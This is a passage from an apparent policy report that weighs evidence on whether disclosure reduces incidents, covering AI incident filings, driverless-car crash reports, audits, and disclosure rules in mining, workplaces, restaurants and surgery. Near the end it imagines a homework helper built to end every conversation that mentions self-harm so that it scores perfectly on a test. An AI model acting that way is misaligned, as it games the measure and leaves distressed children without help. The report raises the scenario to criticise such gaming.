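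The informative accounts also reported counts and the totals they came from. "More than 90% of 533 agents joined" limits how many could have refused, while "some agents refused" fits almost any refusal rate. Even when a total is precise, readers need to know what it covers, as Casar's questions about Anthropic's three incidents showed.

The quality of the accounts also depended on who else had evidence. Hugging Face had its own logs and could have contradicted OpenAI if it had described the intrusion as minor. PIRG's conversations with Kumma showed that the bear had failed but not why, and PIRG couldn't see the audit. The weakest accounts concerned things that only the developer could observe, such as the effect of a training signal or the reasoning of on-call staff. Outside investigators are most valuable for those questions, but OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood kept them from examining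 OpenAI's own decisions.

As with assessments, a document's length was a poor guide to how informative it was. A reader could learn more about responsibility from the few paragraphs on GPT-4o's testers than from the 91 pages on the Hugging Face attack, which covered agents but not the company's conduct. On its own subject, though, the 91-page account was the most trustworthy of the documents, largely because the researchers measured and published how much data they were missing.

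## Evidence from AI products on whether disclosure reduces incidents

No study appears to have shown that disclosure by AI companies reduces incidents. Most of the research measures related things, such as what companies told investors, how accurate a product became after bad publicity, or how many employers obeyed a disclosure law. Driverless cars have the best incident data, because companies in the US have had to report crashes since 2021. But the rule covered the whole industry at once, so researchers can't compare companies that had to report with companies that didn't.

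### What a convincing study would need

To find out whether publishing safety reports makes homework helpers safer, a researcher first needs a count of incidents that doesn't depend on disclosure. If the only known incidents are the ones that makers publish, a maker that publishes nothing will appear to have had none. Schools' welfare records would be a better source, because a teacher would note a pupil's distress whatever the company published.

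The study also needs a comparison group of similar products whose makers didn't start publishing. AI models improve quickly, so incident rates could fall across all products for reasons unrelated to disclosure. When publishing is voluntary, careful makers may be more likely to do it, and their products would have been safer anyway. A disclosure law that takes effect in one state but not its neighbour would give a fairer comparison.

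Finally, the researcher needs to know how much people use each product. The table shows what can go wrong when a maker starts collecting and publishing incident reports.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10 million | 20 million |
| True incidents | 200 | 160 |
| Share that become known | 10% | 50% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 80 |
| True incidents per million conversations | 20 | 8 |
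| Recorded incidents per million conversations | 2 | 4 |

Recorded incidents quadruple even though true incidents fall by a fifth. Dividing incidents by use doesn't correct this, because the recorded rate still doubles while the true rate falls by 60%. For the same reason, a company that stopped collecting reports would appear to improve.

Public databases of AI incidents have this weakness because they depend heavily on news coverage. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from news articles. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend shows whether AI is getting safer. A burst of articles about new products would lower the share even if nothing else changed.

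A study also needs enough incidents to detect an effect. If two groups of products get equal use and incidents occur independently, it needs about 350 incidents in the group without disclosure to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. About 50 would be enough to detect a halving. Few individual products have that many publicly known incidents.

### Warnings to investors

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), the largest study to connect disclosure with AI incidents, checked whether companies had warned investors of the kinds of harm that their AI systems later caused. It used company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must describe material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Companies can face legal liability for misleading statements in these filings.

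The study used 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI systems involved. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned each incident one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security weaknesses, and labelled passages in the filings in the same way. Its labels agreed closely with a human's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. An incident counted as previously disclosed if the company's latest annual report, or a quarterly report since then, mentioned the same risk type.

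Only 1,901 incidents had suitable filings both before and after them. Most of the others involved no company that files with the SEC. The study therefore leaves out OpenAI, although the databases link it to more incidents than any filing company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

In 852 of the 1,901 cases, or 45%, the company had already disclosed the risk type. This is a generous measure of warning, since Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosure for an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up during long conversations. Two language models checked a sample of 94 matches, and each judged that the company's passage described the harm in 89. But over 40% of the sampled matches rested on general sentences like Microsoft's, from which a customer would learn almost nothing.

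Warnings also depended on who bore the harm. By the next filing, companies had disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. In November 2024, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet mentioned no such risk in its filings before or after. When Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, companies would have warned in advance of 29% of the harms to society, compared with 1% in reality, so chance doesn't explain the gap. They attribute it to companies disclosing harms that could cost them money. A crash victim can sue a car maker, but people who get worse news coverage usually have no claim against anyone.

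Companies changed little after an incident:

| Before the incident | In the next filing | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Risk type disclosed | Passage unchanged | 378 |
| Risk type disclosed | Passage revised, with nothing new about the risk | 368 |
| Risk type disclosed | New information about the risk in general | 66 |
| Risk type disclosed | New text about the technology, product or harm involved | 23 |
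| Risk type disclosed | Incident itself reported, there or in a separate filing | 10 |
| Risk type disclosed | Risk type no longer disclosed | 7 |
| Risk type not disclosed | Risk type added or incident reported | 99 |
| Risk type not disclosed | Still not disclosed | 950 |

The timing also suggests that companies weren't mainly responding to their own failures. Companies began disclosing a new type of risk 972 times, and only 6% of these disclosures came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. About 94% of all 972 came in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

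All of this evidence is about what companies disclose, not whether disclosure prevents incidents. The study's sample includes only incidents, so it would leave out any case where writing a warning led a company to fix its product and nobody was hurt.

The study also doesn't measure how much people used AI. As companies disclosed more risks, the number of incidents in the sample roughly doubled, from about 50 a quarter in 2021 to about 95 in the first half of 2026. People used AI far more by 2026, so this increase doesn't show that disclosure causes incidents. Showing that disclosure reduces them would require figures on use.

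Another difficulty is that a company facing an obvious hazard is likely to have both more warnings and more incidents, even if the warnings help. Tesla, for example, had disclosed the risk type before 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% at Meta, because it had warned for years about accidents involving its driver-assistance features.

Allmendinger and colleagues mention a few cases where companies did act. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. The researchers attribute these changes to pressure from courts, regulators and the press rather than to disclosure. Disclosing a risk in a filing might still help by making managers monitor it, but the researchers didn't test this.

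### Filings and share prices after an incident

In a second study, *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined whether investors could learn about particular incidents from later filings. They took 307 incidents involving 21 US-listed companies and searched each company's main filings from the 12 months after each incident. They had registered their methods in advance.

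Companies specifically disclosed four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%. For three more, they disclosed a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, without properly describing the incident. For 278, they offered only general language about the technology or the kind of harm, and that language matched both in only 84 cases. For the remaining 22, the researchers found nothing related.

The incidents that companies disclosed to investors mostly had financial or legal consequences. The property website Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its driverless-car company. Severity made no detectable difference to whether an incident was disclosed, but with only seven disclosed cases, the study could easily have missed one.

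Chincholikar and Chawla checked their search by reading all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents in full, and found no disclosures they had missed. But they didn't look at company blogs or press releases, so they could have counted a company as silent even if it had described an incident there. They also don't claim that the companies broke the law, since many of the incidents may not have mattered to investors.

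Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar figure, with companies themselves reporting 1.7% of incidents. The two results aren't fully independent, because both teams used the AI Incident Database. Still, given both results, securities filings are a poor source for counting incidents.

Disclosure could give companies a reason to prevent incidents if it helps investors find out about them and share prices fall as a result. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' market value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures had a larger effect than older ones. Accuracy failures hurt share prices most and fairness failures least, so investors may give companies little reason to prevent discrimination.

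*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports a much larger average loss of 21%. It covers only five firms, so one collapse could account for most of that average.

According to Allmendinger and colleagues, a 2026 article by Jiang and colleagues found that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may simply have allowed for the risk when they bought the shares. The smaller reaction could encourage companies to disclose risks, but it could also weaken their incentive to prevent incidents by reducing the penalty for having one. None of these studies measured whether companies had fewer incidents after their share prices fell.

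### Crash reports for driverless cars

Driverless cars come closer to meeting the requirements for a convincing study, because crashes are easier to define than harmful conversations and other people often witness them. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required makers and operators to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars. The requirement also applies, with some differences, to cars with driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while a person supervises.

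NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which sets the current rules, requires a company to report a crash on a public road if the system was on during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. The company has five days to report if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, a cyclist or anyone else outside a car. For self-driving cars, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies include less serious crashes of self-driving cars in a report due the following month.

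The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news article or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't confirmed the facts. This makes it harder for a company to delay by investigating slowly. NHTSA can seek fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA intends to publish most of what companies file, but it lets them ask to keep three items confidential:

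- the version of the driving system
- whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for
- the written account of the crash

The agency may refuse such a request. If it agrees, outsiders can still count the crash and see how serious it was, but they lose the information that would best explain the cause. They also can't easily check whether a new version of the software has fixed a problem.

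The rules changed in June 2025, partly because companies found them burdensome.

| | Until June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the most serious crashes | One day | Five days |
| Minor crashes of self-driving cars | All reportable | Mainly damage above $1,000, or crashes in which the car was alone or hit something |
| A month with no crashes | Company files a report confirming this | No report |
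| Several companies responsible for one car | Each may have to report | Usually one report is enough |

NHTSA says in *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) that its staff often didn't follow up on a one-day report for several days, and that most companies contacted the agency directly after a particularly serious crash. It also found that duplicate reports had little value and sometimes caused confusion. It expects companies to spend about 19,200 hours a year on reporting, down from an earlier estimate of 31,300.

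These are sensible reasons, but the changes make trends harder to interpret. A fall in reported minor crashes after June 2025 could be due entirely to the new threshold. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting only crashes that caused injuries, which remain reportable. Companies also no longer have to confirm that they had no crashes to report in a given month, so when one files nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it had nothing to report or failed to file.

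The order also covers only crashes. A car that stops in front of a fire engine or narrowly misses a child doesn't trigger a report unless it hits something or contributes to a collision, though NHTSA can ask about such events separately.

### What outsiders learned from the reports

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), shows how much work the data need. The researchers took reports from 2021 to 2024 and first removed hundreds of duplicates. They then removed about a quarter of the remaining crashes because the system was off, the car wasn't on a public road or no real crash had occurred, which left 736. These could include a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot, which a human driver would rarely report to the police. The researchers judged that a person would probably have reported only 22%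 of the crashes.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had 89 of these more serious crashes, 64 of them with no human supervising. Its driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in the period, so they had about 1.3 serious crashes per million miles. IIHS found that this was 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places, which implies a human rate of about four per million miles. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

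Cruise had 50 such crashes, but IIHS couldn't say whether Cruise's cars were safer than Waymo's, because companies don't have to report how many miles they drive and only Waymo publishes the figure. Requiring every company to report its mileage would probably help outside researchers more than adding another field to the crash form. IIHS concluded that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

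According to NHTSA, some companies also wrongly recorded driver-assistance systems as self-driving ones in their reports, or the reverse, and the agency is working with them to correct the records.

These results concern incidents, but they compare self-driving cars with human drivers, so they don't show what would have happened without the reporting rule. No national record of self-driving car crashes existed before 2021, so nobody can compare the years before and after. Since 2014, California has required reports from companies testing these cars, but a comparison with other states would need records from those states too.

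Reporting could still reduce crashes by helping NHTSA find defects and get them fixed. NHTSA describes the reports as a primary source of information about possible defects in these systems, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting essential to the agency's oversight. To estimate the benefit, a researcher would need to know which recalls began with a report and how many crashes the repairs prevented.

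### Cruise's missing details

Companies can file incomplete reports even when the law requires them to report. On 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise robotaxi then struck her and dragged her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries. According to NHTSA, two of the reports Cruise filed left out what happened after the impact. Cruise later released a law firm's 100-page report on the company's failures, according to Engadget's *GM’s Cruise fined $1.5 million for omitting details*.

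California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's licence to carry passengers without a driver. Cruise suspended driverless operations across the country, and a month after the crash it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Fortune, 2024). In September 2024, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and required a plan for better compliance and two years of extra reporting, including on traffic violations and software updates.

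In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record, intending to influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). It agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold back a charge while the company meets their conditions. The agreement runs for three years, according to Claims Journal (2024). California's utilities commission had already fined Cruise $112,500 over the crash, and the injured woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million, according to SFist (2024).

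The three penalties total about $2.1 million, less than half of 1% of the $478 million impact General Motors reported for Cruise. Losing permission to operate probably mattered far more than the fines. Regulators said the cars were a danger to the public, so it's hard to separate the cost of the incomplete account from the cost of the crash.

The Cruise case is mainly evidence about compliance, but it also shows a limit of crash counts. Cruise reported the collision, so a crash count would have included it, but a researcher relying on the first reports would have missed the most serious thing the car did. Nobody can use Cruise's later crash record to judge whether the penalties or the recall worked, because the company had stopped its driverless service.

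### Waymo's figures for 2026

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were involved in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 95% lower.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but its calculation is easier to check than most safety claims by AI companies. The crash data come from reports it must file with NHTSA, and it lists the report numbers so that researchers can repeat the analysis. The IIHS study, which used a different method and covered an earlier period, found 81% fewer injury crashes. The agreement between the two analyses makes a large reduction in injuries believable.

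The exact figure depends on Waymo's assumptions. Waymo raises the injury rate for human drivers because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The adjustment is reasonable, but it uses a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 55 more of these crashes than its cars did, which implies that its cars had about three. It classifies the crashes from police reports and marks the severity as unknown if it can't get a report in time. A few unknown cases could therefore change the percentage noticeably, but not enough to eliminate such a large difference.

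Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider it a limitation that the cars travel only on city roads Waymo has already mapped. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes tired and drunk drivers. Many passengers would want to know how Waymo compares with a sober taxi driver in a modern car.

Outsiders can measure the safety of Waymo's cars by combining mandatory crash reports with the company's voluntary mileage data, but the figures don't show that publishing the data made the cars safer. Waymo may publish its mileage because its results are good, as the unraveling argument predicts, while companies with worse results keep theirs private.

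### Face analysis and hiring software

The best-known example of a company improving after bad publicity involves software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit that named Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. All three companies' products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

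Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the products again for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for this group. Allmendinger and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that public disclosure gives AI companies a reason to reduce risks.

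This is better evidence about cause than the studies of filings, because Raji and Buolamwini compared the named companies' products before and after the companies were named, and included other companies for comparison. But they measured Amazon and Kairos only once, so they couldn't show that those products hadn't improved over the same period. They also used the same set of photographs both times, so a company could have improved its product for those photographs in particular.

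The results concern product quality, since the audit counted errors in tests, not people harmed by the software in use. The companies didn't publish the damaging results themselves, so the case is more direct evidence for independent testing that names companies than for voluntary disclosure. In June 2020 IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Both decisions came during nationwide protests about policing, so it is difficult to say how much the audits contributed.

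Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit and post a summary online. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found audits for 18, or about 5%.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool plays a large enough part in the decision. Employers largely judge this for themselves. A job applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is ignoring the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same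 companies.

The New York results measure compliance and can't show whether audits reduce discrimination, partly because so few employers posted an audit. Testing this would require hiring outcomes from employers with and without audits, collected independently of what the employers chose to publish.

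## Evidence from other industries on whether disclosure reduces incidents

Unlike those studying AI, researchers studying older industries can compare companies that were covered by disclosure rules with companies that weren't, using records of harm that didn't come only from the companies. The results are mixed. Publicity about safety violations probably made mines and other workplaces safer. Data-breach notices seem to have had a small effect, a famous finding about restaurant grades has not held up well, and report cards on heart surgery left some patients worse off. In most of these cases, inspectors or government agencies produced the information, so the studies are better evidence on publicising outside findings than on companies publishing their own.

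### Mine safety records

In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a disclosure rule to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about finance. Mine owners registered with the SEC had to list serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their financial reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, the owner had four business days to report it separately. The rule has no materiality threshold, so owners must list these citations even if investors wouldn't care about them. AI companies can leave out AI risks from the same filings if the risks wouldn't matter to investors.

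All of this information was already public. The Mine Safety and Health Administration had posted inspections, violations and injuries online since 2000, but few people visited its website, and outsiders struggled to work out which mines belonged to which parent company. The rule therefore tested whether showing known facts to more people changes what companies do.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compares mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners don't, from 2002 to 2013. The disclosure rule applied only to the first group, but both groups had the same inspectors and safety laws. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at the other mines from the change at the covered mines. For example, if injuries had fallen by 0.3 per 100 workers at the covered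 mines and by 0.1 at the others, the estimated effect of the rule would be a reduction of 0.2 per 100 workers.

Citations per inspection hour fell about 11% and injuries per hour worked fell about 13% at the covered mines, relative to the other mines. The researchers counted only injuries that caused death, permanent disability or at least a week's absence, because owners can't easily hide those. Covered mines averaged 1.45 such injuries per 200,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 100 people, so a 13% fall means about one fewer serious injury a year for every 500 workers.

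The improvement had a cost. At coal mines, output per hour fell by 7.1%, which Christensen and colleagues estimate raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. (Their abstract gives 0.9% as the fall in productivity itself, which appears to be a slip.)

The disaster itself may have put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones, even without a new rule, and this is the main challenge to the result. The researchers found that the two groups of mines had followed similar trends before 2010 and had reacted similarly to a 2006 safety law that followed another disaster and covered every mine. Listed companies didn't start selling their most dangerous mines to private owners more often. Minor citations fell along with serious ones, which suggests that inspectors weren't sparing listed companies by downgrading serious citations to minor ones. The result is fairly convincing, although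 public anger could have had a different effect in 2010 than in 2006.

Pressure from investors may partly explain the fall in injuries. Before the rule, share prices barely moved when the agency posted an imminent-danger order on its website. Once owners also had to report these orders to the SEC, their shares fell an average of 0.7% over five days. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investing. The share-price result is only marginally significant, so this explanation is less certain than the fall in injuries itself.

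### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they regulate each year. In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. The Southeast already had such a rule. When a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, received penalties of $73,275 in April 2009, the local newspaper reported it the same day.

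*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with a $39,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $41,000 penalty, but only the larger penalty triggers a press release. OSHA hadn't announced the cutoff publicly, so employers had little chance to negotiate a penalty below it. Johnson then looked at what happened at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres of the penalised one.

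*Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, reports that those neighbours had 73% fewer violations and fewer serious injuries after a press release. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. In a 2017 draft, Johnson had put the number at 40 or more and called that figure conservative, so the comparison depends heavily on how it is calculated.

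The effect is surprisingly large. Earlier research found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%, so reading about a neighbour's inspection would have to influence employers more than being inspected themselves. That is possible, because news coverage is public, unlike an inspection, but the size of the effect is a reason to replicate the study elsewhere.

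Johnson found that press releases led employers to improve safety only in areas with strong unions. The most likely explanation is that workers used the publicity to demand safer conditions, and employers acted to avoid a confrontation.

### Data-breach notices

Many US states require companies to tell people when their personal data is lost or stolen. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission as states adopted these laws at different times, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by about 6%. An earlier version of the study, covering 2002 to 2007, had found a reduction of 2%, as Schneier reported at the time in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

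A small effect is not surprising, because company breaches cause at most 35% of the identity thefts whose origin is known. A law that prevented every breach would still leave most of those thefts. Counts of reported thefts also have the same weakness as counts of incident reports about AI products. A breach notice prompts people to check their accounts, and some will discover and report a theft they would otherwise have missed. The laws could therefore reduce identity theft more than they reduce reports of it.

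The 6% figure also doesn't show that companies had fewer breaches. According to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), the laws could lead companies to improve security to protect their reputation or avoid lawsuits, and could lead customers to protect themselves after a notice. If customers froze their credit after each notice, identity theft would fall even if companies lost as much data as before. The paper calls the laws' effectiveness "far from settled".

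Kesari points out in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that state breach notification laws also differ in their duties to inform regulators, their means of enforcement, and the likelihood of harm that triggers a notice. An average effect across states could therefore combine some useful laws with others that do nothing.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within two months, the county was using its existing inspections to give restaurants letter grades to display in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more revenue than those with a B, whereas before the grades, revenue had not responded to inspection scores. Hospital admissions for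 foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

The hospital finding became influential. Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the hospital finding in 61% of the debates it identified. Ho and colleagues had also believed the finding, and re-examined it only after they found that a 20% effect would be hard to detect in their own Seattle trial.

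Ho and colleagues found two problems with Jin and Leslie's analysis. Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which peaked around 1994 and probably came mainly from one large egg ranch. First, Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, so they captured the decline but not the peak. Second, they used the rest of California for comparison, although the outbreak had largely spared the north. When Ho and colleagues ran the same analysis on other Southern California counties, they found the same apparent effect of grading, even though none had changed its grading policy. In 1998, the first year of grades in Los Angeles, reported salmonella cases fell by 20% there and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades.

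The other problem was in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie compared foodborne illness with other digestive disorders, which kitchen hygiene shouldn't affect. The calculation should be:

effect = (change in foodborne illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other disorders in Los Angeles − change elsewhere).

After grading began, admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 17% both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California. Admissions for other digestive disorders rose by about 8% in Los Angeles and 9% in the rest of the region. Because both kinds of admissions changed by nearly the same amount in the two areas, the estimated effect of grading is close to zero. The original model instead used a single trend for both kinds of illness in the comparison area, a fall of about 5%. Compared with that trend, Los Angeles seemed to have unusually few admissions for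 foodborne illness and unusually many for other disorders, which together made grading appear to reduce foodborne admissions by about a quarter.

Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion in a reply, but narrowed it. Admissions in Los Angeles clearly fell relative to those in central and northern California, but not relative to those in the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too.

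In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) consider it unlikely that grading caused the 20% drop in illness. The benefit would have had to reach ten counties and 55,000 square miles in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors could have graded most of the 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles itself. Illness had also been falling since 1994. Their account is more convincing, so the 20% figure is no longer good evidence that grades prevent illness.

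Nobody in this exchange retested the findings on scores and revenue, so grades may still have changed how restaurants and diners behaved. Some evidence from New York City also supports grading. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a comparison of salmonella infections in the city and the rest of the state, before and after the city introduced grades. Infections were already declining in both places, so the result depends on how closely the city would have followed the rest of the state's trend without grades.

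The grades may also be unreliable. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) examined over 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places and found serious problems with how grading was designed and carried out. In New York, scores depended too much on which inspector visited.

### Report cards on heart surgery

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of individual hospitals and surgeons for bypass surgery. The aim was to steer patients towards the best hospitals and surgeons and shame the others into improving. But surgeons can also lower their death rates by turning away the patients most likely to die.

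Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and 20 who each have a 10% risk. The expected death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon refuses half of the high-risk patients, the rate falls to 2%, although nobody has received better care. Statisticians can adjust the rates for patients' risk, but surgeons still gain from refusing patients who look sicker in person than they do in the data.

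Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by studying elderly patients who might need heart surgery, including those who never got it. They compared the two states with the rest of the country. The report cards did some good, because a larger share of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. But providers also selected healthier patients for surgery. Overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, particularly among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. The study wouldn't show whether surgeons and hospitals adapted later.

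A researcher who looked only at the published death rates could have declared the policy a success.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Two law professors think failures like this are typical. Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, which summarises a book with Carl Schneider, that mandated disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good." They argue that people don't read disclosures, don't understand the ones they read, and face so many that each new one makes the others less useful. Attempts to simplify disclosures have mostly disappointed. They think lawmakers like disclosure because it lets them avoid harder decisions.

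In The Regulatory Review's *Response to Disclosurites*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider say that they are criticising only rules that make one party to a transaction inform the other, such as a lender's duty to a borrower. They exclude reports that a government collects to regulate, such as those on a factory's emissions. By that definition, their argument applies to a chatbot's safety page for parents but not to a confidential report to a regulator.

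Ginger Jin, co-author of the Los Angeles study, replied in The Regulatory Review that disclosure can work even when consumers do nothing. Customers can rarely switch water supplier, but large utilities that had to disclose contaminants reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%. Dialysis centres with poor public ratings later had lower death rates, although the ratings didn't change how many patients they treated. Some of that improvement could be chance, since centres tend to do better after an unusually bad year.

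Jin also describes a voluntary scheme in Maricopa County, Arizona, that let restaurants choose whether to post their grade. Only 57.6% of inspections led to an online grade, and 48% of the restaurants that didn't disclose had an A. Contrary to the unraveling argument, a diner who assumed the worst about a restaurant without a posted grade would have been wrong about half the time. Violations per inspection fell only slightly.

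David Weil, Mary Graham and Archon Fung take a middle position in *Targeting Transparency* (2013), explaining why some transparency policies succeed while many fail, though they don't answer Ben-Shahar and Schneider directly. In their account, a policy works only if people notice the information, understand it and change what they choose, and companies then notice those choices and respond by reducing the risk. They advise governments to consider other tools when there is no agreed measure, when the risk is hard to explain, or when no agency has the capacity to oversee the system.

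Their more hopeful view relied partly on restaurant grades, which they cited as a highly effective rating. The reanalysis weakens that example but not the chain, which the evidence on mines and unions supports.

### What the more successful policies had in common

The table compares the five policies on three conditions that seem to matter.

| Policy | Comparable measure | People able to act | Outside source of truth | Result |
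|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine records in financial reports | Citations and deaths | Investors and managers | Federal inspectors | Fewer serious injuries |
| Workplace press releases | Violations and penalties | Workers with strong unions | Federal inspectors | Fewer violations and injuries |
| Data-breach notices | None | Customers, to some extent | Often only the company | Small fall in identity theft |
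| Restaurant grades | Letter grade | Diners | County inspectors | Higher scores, disputed effect on illness |
| Surgery report cards | Death rate | Patients and their doctors | Published health data | Worse health for the sickest |

The two clearest successes met all three conditions. The surgery report cards also met them but went wrong, apparently because surgeons had an easier way to improve the number than getting better at surgery. Meeting the three conditions therefore isn't enough if companies can improve the measure without reducing harm.

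The way people receive the information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment that put San Francisco's hygiene scores on Yelp, a restaurant review site. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced intentions by a further 9%, and made those restaurants less likely to receive another warning. The mine-safety rule worked similarly, by moving information from an obscure website to reports that investors already read.

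### How AI safety assessments compare

AI developers have no measure that can be compared across companies as easily as mining's injuries per 200,000 hours. Each developer chooses its own tests, and even one model's results can vary widely with how a test is set up. A rate of serious incidents per million conversations would be closer to the mining figure, but developers would have to agree on what counts as serious and publish how much people use their products. Such a rate is possible when the harm is easy to recognise, as with Waymo's injury crashes per million miles.

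Any such measure could also tempt developers to behave like the surgeons. The homework helper's maker could program it to end every conversation that mentions self-harm. The helper would then score perfectly on a test that counted only harmful replies, but a distressed 13-year-old would get no help. A better test would also count how often the helper refused to engage, just as a fair report card would include the patients surgeons turned away.

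Readers of AI assessments differ in how much pressure they can put on developers. Large business customers can refuse to buy, and skilled staff can threaten to leave, which gives them some of the leverage that union members had. A parent can choose another homework helper, but only if there is one with a better assessment. People harmed by a model they have never used, such as victims of a cyberattack, cannot take their business elsewhere. Johnson's results suggest that publicity may do little for them unless a regulator, a court or an organised group can act on it.

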